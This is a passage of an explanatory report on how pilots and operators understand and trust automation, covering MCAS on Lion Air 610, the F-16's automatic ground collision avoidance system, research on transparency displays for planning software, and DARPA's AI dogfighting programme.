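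Most of the pilots did well on routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Experience helped with some unusual tasks. All six trainees failed to explain what would happen if they selected too steep a climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Experienced pilots still had gaps in their knowledge, partly because they could manage most flights with a few familiar methods. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask pilots whether they understand their automation.

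Sarter and Woods argue that poor displays and gaps in pilots' mental models compound each other, because a pilot who doesn't notice a mode change can't learn from it. They recommend fewer modes, better displays and training in unusual situations.

### MCAS, a function missing from the manual

The pilots in the simulator knew that their aircraft had an autothrottle. But Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued on Lion Air crash* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that neither the flight manual nor crew training included MCAS.

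MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, which can make a wing stall and lose lift. It relied on only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, one of these sensors was 21 degrees out of alignment.

The crew had alarms to deal with before MCAS acted. Flight-recorder data in *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* show that when the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. Four seconds after take-off, the first officer called out that the two airspeed readings disagreed. One showed 164 knots and the other 173. MCAS began pushing the nose down once the pilots had retracted the flaps.

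None of these alarms identified MCAS. The cockpit's trim wheels turned, but they would have turned for any function that moved the tail. A pilot's normal response to a stall warning is to lower the nose, and the aircraft was already lowering it by itself. Another alert could have shown that the two angle sensors disagreed, which would have pointed to the source of the trouble, but it was not active. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the investigators recommended activating it.

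The pilots could feel that something was wrong. Early data reported by Fortune (2018) suggest that they pulled on the control column with up to 100 pounds of force. They kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes before the final dive.

Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They didn't know about MCAS either, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit's spare seat helped them regain control. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, they overrode the automation manually and continued to Jakarta. A crew could therefore stop MCAS without knowing what it was, if they recognised what the aircraft was doing and knew how to take over. But their captain did not fully report the problems, leaving out the shaking column, so maintenance staff did not investigate. Pilots who had heard of MCAS might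 have known what to report.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may be disoriented, unconscious from the forces of a tight turn, or concentrating too hard on a target. Air Force Materiel Command put the F-16's losses from such crashes at 87 aircraft and 69 lives between 1979 and just before the new system entered service. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

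Earlier systems warned the pilot, but an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented one may misread the warning or pull in the wrong direction. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft, flies it away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how automatic ground avoidance works. The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, based on its current motion, weight, configuration, and available thrust. The calculated path starts with a short delay, during which the aircraft continues as before. The aircraft then rolls to wings level, pulls up at 5 g, at which the pilot feels five times their normal weight, and climbs straight ahead.

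The software compares this path with a stored digital map of ground heights, so the aircraft needs no extra terrain sensor. It scans an area of the map around the predicted path, divides it into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band, which produces a single side-on profile of the terrain. The software therefore treats a peak near the edge of the scanned area as if it were directly ahead. This may cause an unnecessary recovery, but it leaves some margin for error in the aircraft's position or path.

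The software predicts the aircraft's escape path, and the recovery begins the instant that path touches the terrain profile, according to Fighter Sweep. An F-16 can therefore dive straight at a hill without triggering the recovery as long as a pull-up would still clear the hill. When a pull-up would only just clear it, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls at about 5 g until the aircraft is safe from the terrain.

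The project's engineers measured the safety margin in seconds, because a safe height depends on how the aircraft is flying. At 450 knots, an aircraft loses about 540 feet a second in a 45-degree dive but only 66 in a 5-degree dive. A margin of 1.5 seconds therefore means about 800 feet in the steep dive and 100 feet in the shallow one. The test plan began with runs that left at least four seconds to spare and worked down to 1.5 seconds. It covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, vertical dives and inverted flight.

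*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes what the pilot sees before the ground avoidance system acts. Two arrow-shaped chevrons on the head-up display, the glass panel in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, and meet when the system is about to act. The pilot then feels the aircraft roll upright and pull up hard. This manoeuvre is distinctive enough for the pilot to recognise which function is acting, unlike a lit label that reads only AUTO. It may become harder to recognise as the Air Force combines ground avoidance with a system for avoiding other aircraft, because pilots could then have several automatic manoeuvres to tell apart.

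Pilots can overrule Auto GCAS in advance by turning it off or changing its mode, but the U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026) restricts this choice. Pilots must have the system on for every flight, and should turn it off only if a known malfunction makes it unsafe. They choose among three modes (NORM, MIN and SHOW), and each wing decides when to use one other than NORM. The manual suggests airshows, close formation flying and some low-altitude training. A pilot who is disoriented but conscious can also start an automatic recovery by hand. Nobody has time to check whether a recovery is necessary in the last second or two before impact, so the most important decisions are the ones pilots make beforehand.

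### Why preventing collisions came third

Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots could turn the system off.

The F-16 fleet lost about three aircraft a year to crashes of this kind, so most pilots would never need a rescue. Unless false activations were extremely rare, nearly every activation they experienced would be false. A pilot who had gone through several pointless pull-ups, perhaps during an attack, would have good reason to switch the system off, and would then lose its protection. A false activation can also be dangerous, for example if it pulls an F-16 into another aircraft in its formation. Skoog's rule is that the system should manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make the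 situation worse.

To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. These flights gave the developers the moment after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. The system has to act between these two moments, an interval that Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance budget".

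The interval is short, and using it means accepting some risk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. An earlier trigger might prevent a few of the rest, but it would also interrupt many pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes since 2010 to the system's predicted paths, recoveries and height margins, and to the pilot's controls and displays. These changes were meant to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. The 2026 manual requires units to report likely saves, as well as false activations that endangered the aircraft or seriously disrupted a mission. Units must keep the head-up display video from one minute before each of these events to 30 seconds after it, which lets engineers compare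 what the pilot saw with the system's log.

### What F-16 pilots made of it

Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). To find out what changed test pilots' minds, Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base, then interviewed each for between 20 minutes and an hour.

These pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. They would accept an automatic recovery if it started late enough and manoeuvred hard, because a gentle pull-up has to start early. Once satisfied that the system would not interfere with their flying, they were much more willing to accept it. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests. The manoeuvre was familiar too, since pilots already train to level the wings and pull up. They said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system.

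The researchers were concerned that the chevrons, by showing exactly how close an aircraft is to an automatic recovery, could encourage pilots to fly nearer the ground than before and to treat a last resort as a combat tool. The interviews did not show pilots doing this. But more information can make reliance worse if it leads people to take risks the designers did not plan for.

Fifteen test pilots are a small group, and an unusual one because they had repeatedly watched the system recover an aircraft, whereas a squadron pilot might never see it act. In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) then studied trust among operational fighter pilots. Their work was part of a larger programme of interviews and surveys that reached about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018, according to Air Force Research Laboratory slides published by the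 National Academies. According to the slides, little was known about activations outside testing, and engineers used the results to improve the system.

Once the system began saving pilots in service, squadron pilots saw some of the evidence that test pilots already had. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. It pulled the first out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a foreign trainee who survived after losing consciousness in flight. Stories like these are likely to persuade other pilots because they involve people in the same job and a crash that would almost certainly have happened otherwise.

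It is harder to tell how much the saves added to pilots' trust. ASASI's 2017 slides list four confirmed saves but credit the growth of trust to visibility, a transparent design, repeated improvements, and interviews and surveys of pilots. The saves and these other developments all came in the same few years, so a squadron's trust might have risen because of a save, because nuisance activations became rarer, or because pilots who had once flown without the system were leaving.

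The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest published count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the manufacturer's may include a later save. Both counts depend on someone's judgement about whether the pilot would have recovered without help. They also leave out nuisance activations, which a pilot would want to know about when deciding whether to trust the system.

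### When a pilot can do without the reasoning

Auto GCAS makes more complicated calculations than MCAS did, but pilots can use it without understanding them, mainly because of what they have to do next. In an abandoned take-off, the right action depends on the autothrottle's mode. The Lion Air pilots had to work out that something was moving the tail and then stop it. When Auto GCAS starts a necessary recovery, the pilot can let it finish without needing an explanation, which the trainee who lost consciousness could not have read.

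F-16 pilots still need a basic mental model of the system. They have to know that it exists, that it acts only when a crash is imminent, how the recovery feels and whether it is switched on. They don't need to know how the software turns a landscape into a profile. The Lion Air crews had no mental model of MCAS, and even a single page about it in the manual would have given them something to look for.

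The pilots also rely on other people's tests. By 2009 an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development, and more than 40 pilots had evaluated them. Testing on this scale is useful because the task is narrow and anyone can see whether the aircraft cleared the hill. Testers can also check the stored map, whereas MCAS depended on one sensor that could fail between flights. The software also monitors its own data, but a pilot cannot check in the last second whether that monitoring has worked.

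Auto GCAS gives some support to the argument that users do not need explanations, but only for software that does one well-tested thing and hands back control within seconds. The learned software that now flies some test aircraft has a much wider range of behaviour, so a pilot cannot prepare for it by learning one trigger and one manoeuvre. Recommendations are harder still, because a commander who receives a suggested target has to decide whether to attack it and may never find out whether the suggestion was right.

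## Displays that show a machine's aims, reasons and uncertainty

An operator who receives a recommended plan needs grounds for accepting or rejecting it. During the 2010s, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida tried to display those grounds on screen. They worked on transparency, the extent to which a display shows a system's current aims, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Explanation is a narrower term for information about why a system produced a particular output.

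The researchers mostly studied planning software and simulated robots, not weapons. Some of their designs included machine learning, but in the main experiments on advice, the researchers controlled when the software was wrong. The results are therefore more about how people use information on a screen than how machine-learning software fails.

### Three kinds of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, comprehending and projecting. They then listed what a system would have to show about itself to support each one:

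- Level 1 covers what the system is doing, including its current state, its goal and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why it is doing it, including constraints on its choice, such as fuel or a no-fly zone.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

In Endsley's theory, awareness builds from one level to the next. Chen's levels are separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need all of them. Someone with ten seconds to approve a plan might manage with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons.

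### One plan on three displays

Chen and colleagues applied the model to IMPACT, a prototype that would let one operator supervise several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Its design combined planning algorithms with machine learning. The operator would request a ready-made manoeuvre, often by voice, and the software would work out which vehicles to send and how. The following example is invented, but its display uses features from their report.

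A sentry at a coastal base sees a small boat near the fuel jetty after dark. The operator asks the planner to have a drone identify it. The planner recommends drone C, although drone A is closer.

A level 1 display shows the goal and a map with a dashed line from drone C to the jetty. The line turns solid when the operator approves the plan. The display also shows drone C's speed, altitude and remaining fuel. The operator can check that the planner has the right task and the right jetty, but can't tell why it chose C over A. They may well assume the planner made a mistake and send A instead.

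Level 2 adds the reasons for the planner's choice. The size of each drone's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. Drone A's icon is large, but it is faint because A has no night camera. A row of coloured blocks shows how much fuel each part of the plan would use, with a red line at the point where C must refuel. The operator can compare the planner's reasons with what they know. If technicians fitted a night camera to A that afternoon and nobody updated the records, an operator who knows about the camera has good reason to overrule the planner.

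At level 3, the display predicts that C will arrive in six minutes and gives C's chance of identifying the boat. The line on the map widens towards the jetty because the wind there is uncertain, and a red mark shows that the last weather report is three hours old. The operator might still send C but ask a patrol boat to stand by.

Chen and colleagues also describe what the screen should show if a vehicle loses contact. A red cross marks where contact ended, and separate lines show where the vehicle was going, where its program will now take it and where it will go once contact returns. Operators can then see what the automation will do next, a long-standing question among pilots, even though they can no longer query the vehicle.

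A display cannot show information that the planner never had. If the commander wants C held back for a convoy, but nobody has entered that order, the plan will look sound at all three levels.

### How to show doubt

Uncertainty is difficult to display because people read probabilities badly. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise expressed as odds goes from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. They suggest ranges or pictures instead of bare numbers, but say that research on the best format is unclear. In one air-traffic study they cite, colours and symbols showing the likely error in an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than the automation's probability estimate did. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not make them significantly more accurate.

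Another study in their review used green, yellow and red to show the reliability of each source behind a recommendation. When the workload was high, performance dropped less among people who had these colours than among people who didn't. The colours show an operator which part of the advice to check, unlike the 0.87 score on the invented target list. However, Chen and colleagues doubted a design that packed five kinds of evidence into a single icon, because users would have to memorise too many combinations.

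They also recommend that military displays give the chance of mission success instead of the chance of failure. Research on loss aversion suggests that people take bigger risks when a choice looks like a way of avoiding a loss. The advice is a little uncomfortable because an 80 per cent chance of success is the same as a 20 per cent chance of failure, so if the wording changes what a commander decides, the designer has influenced the decision.

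### Understanding, trust and decisions

Greater transparency could help people understand a system, trust it more or make better decisions with it. Researchers often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another. An operator might understand a planner very well but take so long to read its reasons that it is too late to act. Another might trust the planner more simply because the display looks competent.

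Chen and colleagues were explicit that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If the software is poor, a clear view of it should lower an operator's trust. They judged a display by what people did with good and bad advice:

| Recommendation | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Correct acceptance |
| Correct | Overrides it and chooses worse | Incorrect rejection |
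| Wrong | Accepts it | Incorrect acceptance |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses better | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses another bad plan | Error |

A display that only makes people more trusting will increase both correct and incorrect acceptances. Better decisions require more correct acceptances without a matching loss of correct rejections, or the reverse. As the last row of the table shows, an operator can also be right to doubt the software and still have no better plan.

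### Experiments with a drone planner

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants played an operator who directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software offered a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

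The software was wrong on three of the eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, as in the example of drone C and the convoy. A participant who accepted every recommendation would therefore have been right on only five missions. To do better, participants had to work out what the software had left out.

Performance improved as transparency increased, and participants found the display more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase, which is encouraging because a display that shows more usually takes longer to read.

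Participants also trusted the software more at higher levels of transparency. This result is harder to interpret because the software was wrong equally often at every level. Participants may have trusted it too little at the lower levels or too much at the higher ones. The improvement in performance makes excessive trust less of a concern, but a trust rating alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

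In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), participants rated their trust in a simulated robot before and after watching it work. Those who saw more information about the robot reported more trust, and the paper presents this as evidence that their trust was appropriately calibrated. But higher trust is better calibrated only if people had been trusting the robot less than it deserved.

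Researchers then looked at uncertainty separately. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) used a focus group and an experiment to evaluate another display for managing uncrewed vehicles. Showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable, yet participants performed better and relied more on its key parts. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty did not raise operators' trust any further. That need not be a failure, because a user who learns that a plan rests on an old weather report may make a better decision by trusting the plan less.

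### A robot that carries supplies

The squad-robot experiment dealt mainly with understanding. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, studied people working with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. A later review of this research, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the set-up. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a small display. Each of them used four versions:

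- The first showed the robot's location, resources and goal, and its picture of its surroundings and the squad.
- The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time.
- The third added predictions, including when it would arrive and what resources it would use.
- The fourth added uncertainty, drawn as a halo around some of the icons.

The experimenters asked participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood the robot's reasons better with the third version than with the second. This is surprising because both versions showed the reasons, and the third added only predictions. Seeing, for example, a prediction that the robot would run low on power may have helped people make sense of a reason like "save resources". The levels of the model are a useful guide to what a display should contain, but the kinds of information do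 not match the kinds of understanding one to one.

Participants also predicted the robot's next state better with the third version, and they trusted it most. The effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in understanding and 10 per cent in trust. Workload stayed the same. The halos brought no further benefit, and trust was slightly lower with them, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

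Participants could not correct the robot because the researchers had not yet added the controls. The experiment therefore supports the claim that transparency helps people understand a robot, but it does not test whether they would know when to overrule it.

Unusually, the display showed the robot's interpretation of what its human teammates were doing, so a soldier could see, for example, that the robot had mistaken a pause for a halt. The 2018 review calls this two-way communication "bidirectional transparency" and proposes letting soldiers correct such mistakes directly. For a fused track or a target list, an equivalent feature would show the commander's current orders as recorded in the software. The operator with drone C could then have seen that the convoy was missing from that record.

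### When more information made people complacent

Wright's experiments with RoboLeader, planning software that helped a person guide a convoy of three vehicles, put participants under more strain. Participants had other tasks to do at the same time, including watching for targets. The software sometimes recommended a new route, and some of its recommendations were wrong. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared three kinds of message. The simplest only notified participants that the software recommended a change, and the other two gave increasing amounts of its reasoning.

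In the first experiment, participants had independent information only about their current route. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less likely to go along with it complacently. But when the messages also contained information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell and trust became less well calibrated.

Suppose, for example, that the software recommends a detour because of fog and adds that the fog report is an hour old. The operator now has to guess whether the fog has lifted. If they can't find out and have four other things to watch, the easiest choice is to accept the detour. The report's age would be useful to an operator who could check visibility with a vehicle ahead.

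The second experiment partly supports this reading. Participants also had information about the alternative route, and showing them RoboLeader's reasoning made little difference to their complacency. Differences between individuals seemed to matter more; the researchers had tested abilities such as spatial orientation and working memory. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. When screen space is limited, designers might therefore do better to show information about the alternative route than more of the software's reasoning.

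The experiments also had different results for speed. The 2018 review describes work by Helldin and colleagues on people who used an automated classifier to identify targets. Showing them the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty increased their trust and their number of correct classifications. It also slowed them down and increased their workload, which had not happened in Mercado's experiment. Classifying targets is closer to the work of an air-defence crew than choosing a drone is. The Patriot soldiers of 2003 had less than a minute, so a display that improved their judgement by slowing them down might have left them no time to act on that judgement.

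There was little evidence to settle these differences. A report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted five studies that had varied the level of transparency and measured the effects, and several of them shared authors.

### Explanations for learned software

Chen's model works well when a system has reasons that a designer can display, such as drone A's missing night camera. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) explains that even a neural network's developers may not know what a particular arrangement of its connections means, so the designer may have no such reasons to display.

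In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on this problem called Explainable AI. According to Hood, it aimed to create AI models with more interpretable recommendations and so improve people's trust. Chen's group had mostly studied what to put on the display, while DARPA also wanted to change the underlying software so that there would be something intelligible to show.

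The emphasis on improving trust is a weakness of this aim. Increasing trust helps when people are rejecting good software, but an explanation that increases trust in bad software does harm. The four principles for explainable AI from the US standards agency NIST, which Hood also describes, are more demanding. A system should give evidence for its output, and users should be able to understand that evidence. The explanation should reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should give recommendations only in situations it was designed for.

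An operator can judge fairly easily whether an explanation is understandable, but not whether it is accurate. For example, a classifier might label a truck as a missile launcher and highlight the long tube on its back, which looks convincing. If the label actually depended on the sand around the vehicle, because most launchers in the training pictures stood in deserts, the highlight would have made the operator more confident without good reason. The operator could not tell this from the picture or the highlight.

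Early results were still promising. The 2018 review cites a 2015 study by Zhou and Chen in which displays of a machine-learning system's inner processes helped people monitor the system and made them more willing to accept its results. People who are more willing to accept results do not necessarily accept them at the right times, however. Hood also cautions that most studies that found people more receptive to explained output used relatively simple algorithms, whose reasoning is easier to present than a neural network's.

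### Analysts, parked cars and random advice

Hood, a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency on a fellowship at the National Intelligence University, tested explainable recommendations on working professionals. He recruited 75 people with a background in imagery intelligence, of whom 47 finished. They had an average of eight years' experience. Each counted the four-door cars in four blurry satellite images, with help from what they believed was an AI system running six algorithms.

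Half the participants were assigned a version that gave one number. The other half saw a table listing an estimate and statistics for each of the six algorithms. They learned to pick the algorithm with the lowest scores on two measures of how well a statistical model fits its data. In the sample shown to participants, the six estimates ranged from 4 to 26 cars.

The analysts with the table miscounted by an average of 3.94 cars, compared with 6.06 for those who saw a single number. Hood treats this as support for explainable AI, but details of the experiment complicate that conclusion.

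There was no real AI system. Hood generated the recommendations at random around the correct count, so they were right on average but no guide to any particular image. Analysts therefore could not have improved by understanding the software better. Those who had the table did not follow the recommendations measurably more closely than those who did not. The table also did not show which vehicles the system had supposedly counted, which is probably the first thing an imagery analyst would want to know.

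The table still helped people count better. Discussing his experiments together, Hood suggests that participants worked harder. Another possibility is that the six conflicting estimates were a clear sign of doubt. An analyst who sees estimates of 4, 8 and 26 cars side by side has good reason to count again, whereas a single estimate of 4 looks settled. If so, the experiment is better evidence for showing uncertainty than for showing reasons.

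Hood's summary describes the experts as engaging only grudgingly with the more sophisticated output, but his monograph is inconsistent on this point. In the statistical analysis, the more detailed format is associated with less dislike of the system, but in the discussion Hood writes that participants disliked it more. He also gives conflicting accounts of which group felt it had relied more on the AI. It is plausible that professionals worked better with an explanation they disliked, but the evidence that they worked better is much stronger than the evidence that they disliked it.

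A second experiment gives better evidence about what professionals prefer. Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from his agency to count errors in written passages. He let half of them choose between a simple and a detailed format, and about two-thirds of that half chose the simple one. Whichever format they chose, they were as accurate as people assigned the detailed one, and more of them finished (89 per cent against 45).

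The large difference in completion rates weakens the comparison of accuracy, because more than half of the people without a choice dropped out and those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The monograph also prints the same average scores for errors as for self-rated reliance, so the size of the effect on accuracy is uncertain. Giving an analyst a choice of format still takes little effort. It would be harder on a shared command screen, where two officers with different settings might believe they were looking at the same information.

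Hood found another effect of presentation in two experiments in which online volunteers decided whether to produce imaginary films on the advice of a fictional AI system. The advice came either in words, such as "likely", or as a percentage, and for some people the format changed between the practice round and the real one. When it changed, those whom Hood had led to think of themselves as non-experts accepted more of the recommendations, although the advice was no better. The effect was weak in the first experiment, and choosing films is very different from choosing targets. But armed forces do train people on one version of a display and give them another in service, and few would think to check whether the change makes novices more likely to accept the system's advice.

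### From showing more to showing it at the right time

Hood's imagery analysts were the closest of these participants to serving operators, but their task was to count parked cars. Mercado's participants played the role of operators. The convoy and squad-robot studies kept people busy, but in simulations where mistakes hurt nobody. None of this work reproduced the pressure of the last minute aboard the *Vincennes*. Later research, including the Israeli experiments with explanations discussed below, has come closer to studying military users.

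Researchers studying uncrewed ships now face many of the same questions, often with software that uses machine learning. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. It found that unsafe actions by the people supervising such ships from shore cluster in emergencies and in handovers, when a person takes control from the software. Operators have the least time to read about what the system has been doing at these moments, when they most need to know it.

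They recommend showing how close another vessel will come and which collision rule the ship is applying. Ships' officers can check the rule quickly because they already know the collision rules. Learned software would raise NIST's accuracy problem again, since the named rule might correctly describe the ship's turn without having caused it.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a display that would estimate the operator's mental state, possibly from brain activity, and adjust what it explains and when. This could resolve the conflict between Mercado's results and Helldin's, because an operator would get the full reasons during a quiet watch and only the essentials in an emergency. But it would add another function that acts without a command. An operator under stress might not notice that the uncertainty markings had disappeared, just as the airline pilots were slow to notice missing guidance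 symbols. An operator who did notice would still need to know whether the uncertainty itself had gone or the software had stopped showing it.

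## Pilots and learned flight software, 2019 to 2026

The displays that Chen and colleagues designed work best with software that has a goal and reasons to show. Software that has learned to fly a fighter may have neither in a form that anyone can read. It takes in measurements of its own aircraft and the opponent's, and sends commands to the flight controls many times a second.

In 2019 DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to find out whether pilots could work with such software. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019), DARPA expected fighter pilots to soon fly alongside capable drones and act more like team captains. It therefore wanted to study pilots' trust in AI during a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other.

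### How software learns to dogfight

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The result is a policy, which selects an action for each situation. ACE began with the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a knockout tournament of simulated F-16 fights. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) says eight companies took part.

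*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in detail. The entry used a neural network with a single layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. Its inputs included the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and it set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second.

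When an autopilot is climbing to 10,000 feet, a pilot can see whether the aircraft is about to miss that altitude. Lockheed's policy had no target altitude or heading. It made a small movement of the controls every fiftieth of a second, and a turn was the combined result of these movements.

The software did have something like modes. Lockheed trained three policies separately:

- **Control zone** tried to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent could do little to shake it off.
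- **Aggressive shooter** attacked from any direction and preferred the close shots that did most damage.
- **Conservative shooter** also attacked from any direction, but tried to keep a scoring position even if each shot earned little.

A fourth network chose among the other three ten times a second. A cockpit display could show the name of the active policy, but the name might change faster than a pilot could read it. It would also describe what the developers had rewarded in training, which is a weaker guide to what the aircraft will do in the next few seconds than an autopilot mode with a written definition. The names were more useful to the developers, who plotted the choices after a fight to see when the software had switched policies.

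The developers did write down the scoring rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent by holding it within a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500, so it was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An untrained policy would rarely get into that position, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for pointing away from the opponent.

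They also penalised low flying, because an aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight. The penalty reached half its full size at 1,300 feet. The policy could still learn to accept some of the penalty in exchange for a better shot, which an altitude limit in an autopilot would not allow. One early version lost seven of its 300 evaluation fights by going below 1,000 feet. The version that Lockheed entered in the final never lost that way in its 300. That record could give a pilot some reassurance, but nobody could point to a line of the policy that kept the aircraft above 1,000 feet.

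The developers also found that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around a millionth, but at 50 commands a second they grew enough to turn some of the software's wins into losses and some losses into wins. Cutting off the extra decimal places was meant to fix this. The problem is still a reason to test a policy on the computer that will fly the aircraft, because a pilot's experience with the policy in a simulator might not carry over completely.

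Lockheed's software came second to an entry from Heron Systems. It also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, taking aggressive shots head-on and from the side and exploiting the pilot's mistakes. The results were impressive, but the setting was easy for software because the simulator gave every policy perfect information about the opponent, with no sensor errors, and "shooting" meant pointing the nose accurately. Five fights against one pilot also give little evidence of how often the software would do something dangerous.

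### A display for a dogfight

ACE had a separate effort on trust. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the software company SoarTech led the effort's first phase, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. In their scenario, the software flies the dogfight while the pilot handles other tasks as a mission commander. The pilot can take over at any time.

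Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes the display that SoarTech built for this pilot in a virtual-reality headset. It added four things to the usual speed, altitude and heading:

| On the display | What it told the pilot |
|---|---|
| An orange or green ring | Whether the software or the pilot was flying |
| The letters O, N and D, with a trend marker | Whether the software assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive |
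| "W30: 75" | An estimated 75 per cent chance of winning within 30 seconds |
| A moving symbol, with sounds | The direction and force of a turn some seconds ahead |

Of the three levels in the transparency model, the display covered the software's current state and its predictions but showed very little of its reasoning. A pilot could see that a hard left turn was coming and that the software classified its position as defensive, but would have to work out whether and how the two were connected.

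Even these four items needed more than a policy that outputs control commands. Warning of a turn requires calculating what the aircraft will do several seconds from now. A separate assessor estimated the chance of winning from the software's past performance in similar situations. Taylor found that different developers' software did not supply equivalent data, so a display that is informative with one company's product might be half empty with another's.

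Another problem was that the software constantly reassessed the fight, often in less than a second. Taylor concluded that the display had to slow these changes down to a rate a person could perceive. This makes the display readable but slightly out of date. If the fight has just turned against the aircraft, the display might still mark the aircraft as offensive for a moment.

Pilots found the O/N/D indicator useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate and would be useful only if it were reliable. The turn warning was not fully working when the pilots tried it. These are a developer's early findings about what pilots liked, and they do not show whether the display helped anyone take over at the right moment.

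Taylor uses Okamura and Yamada's definition of misplaced trust, which compares the software's real chance of success, the pilot's own chance, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. Suppose a pilot would win 60 of 100 similar fights and the software would win 45. If the pilot thinks the software would win 75, the pilot trusts it too much and will leave it in control when they should fly. If the software would win 80 and the pilot guesses 50, the pilot trusts it too little.

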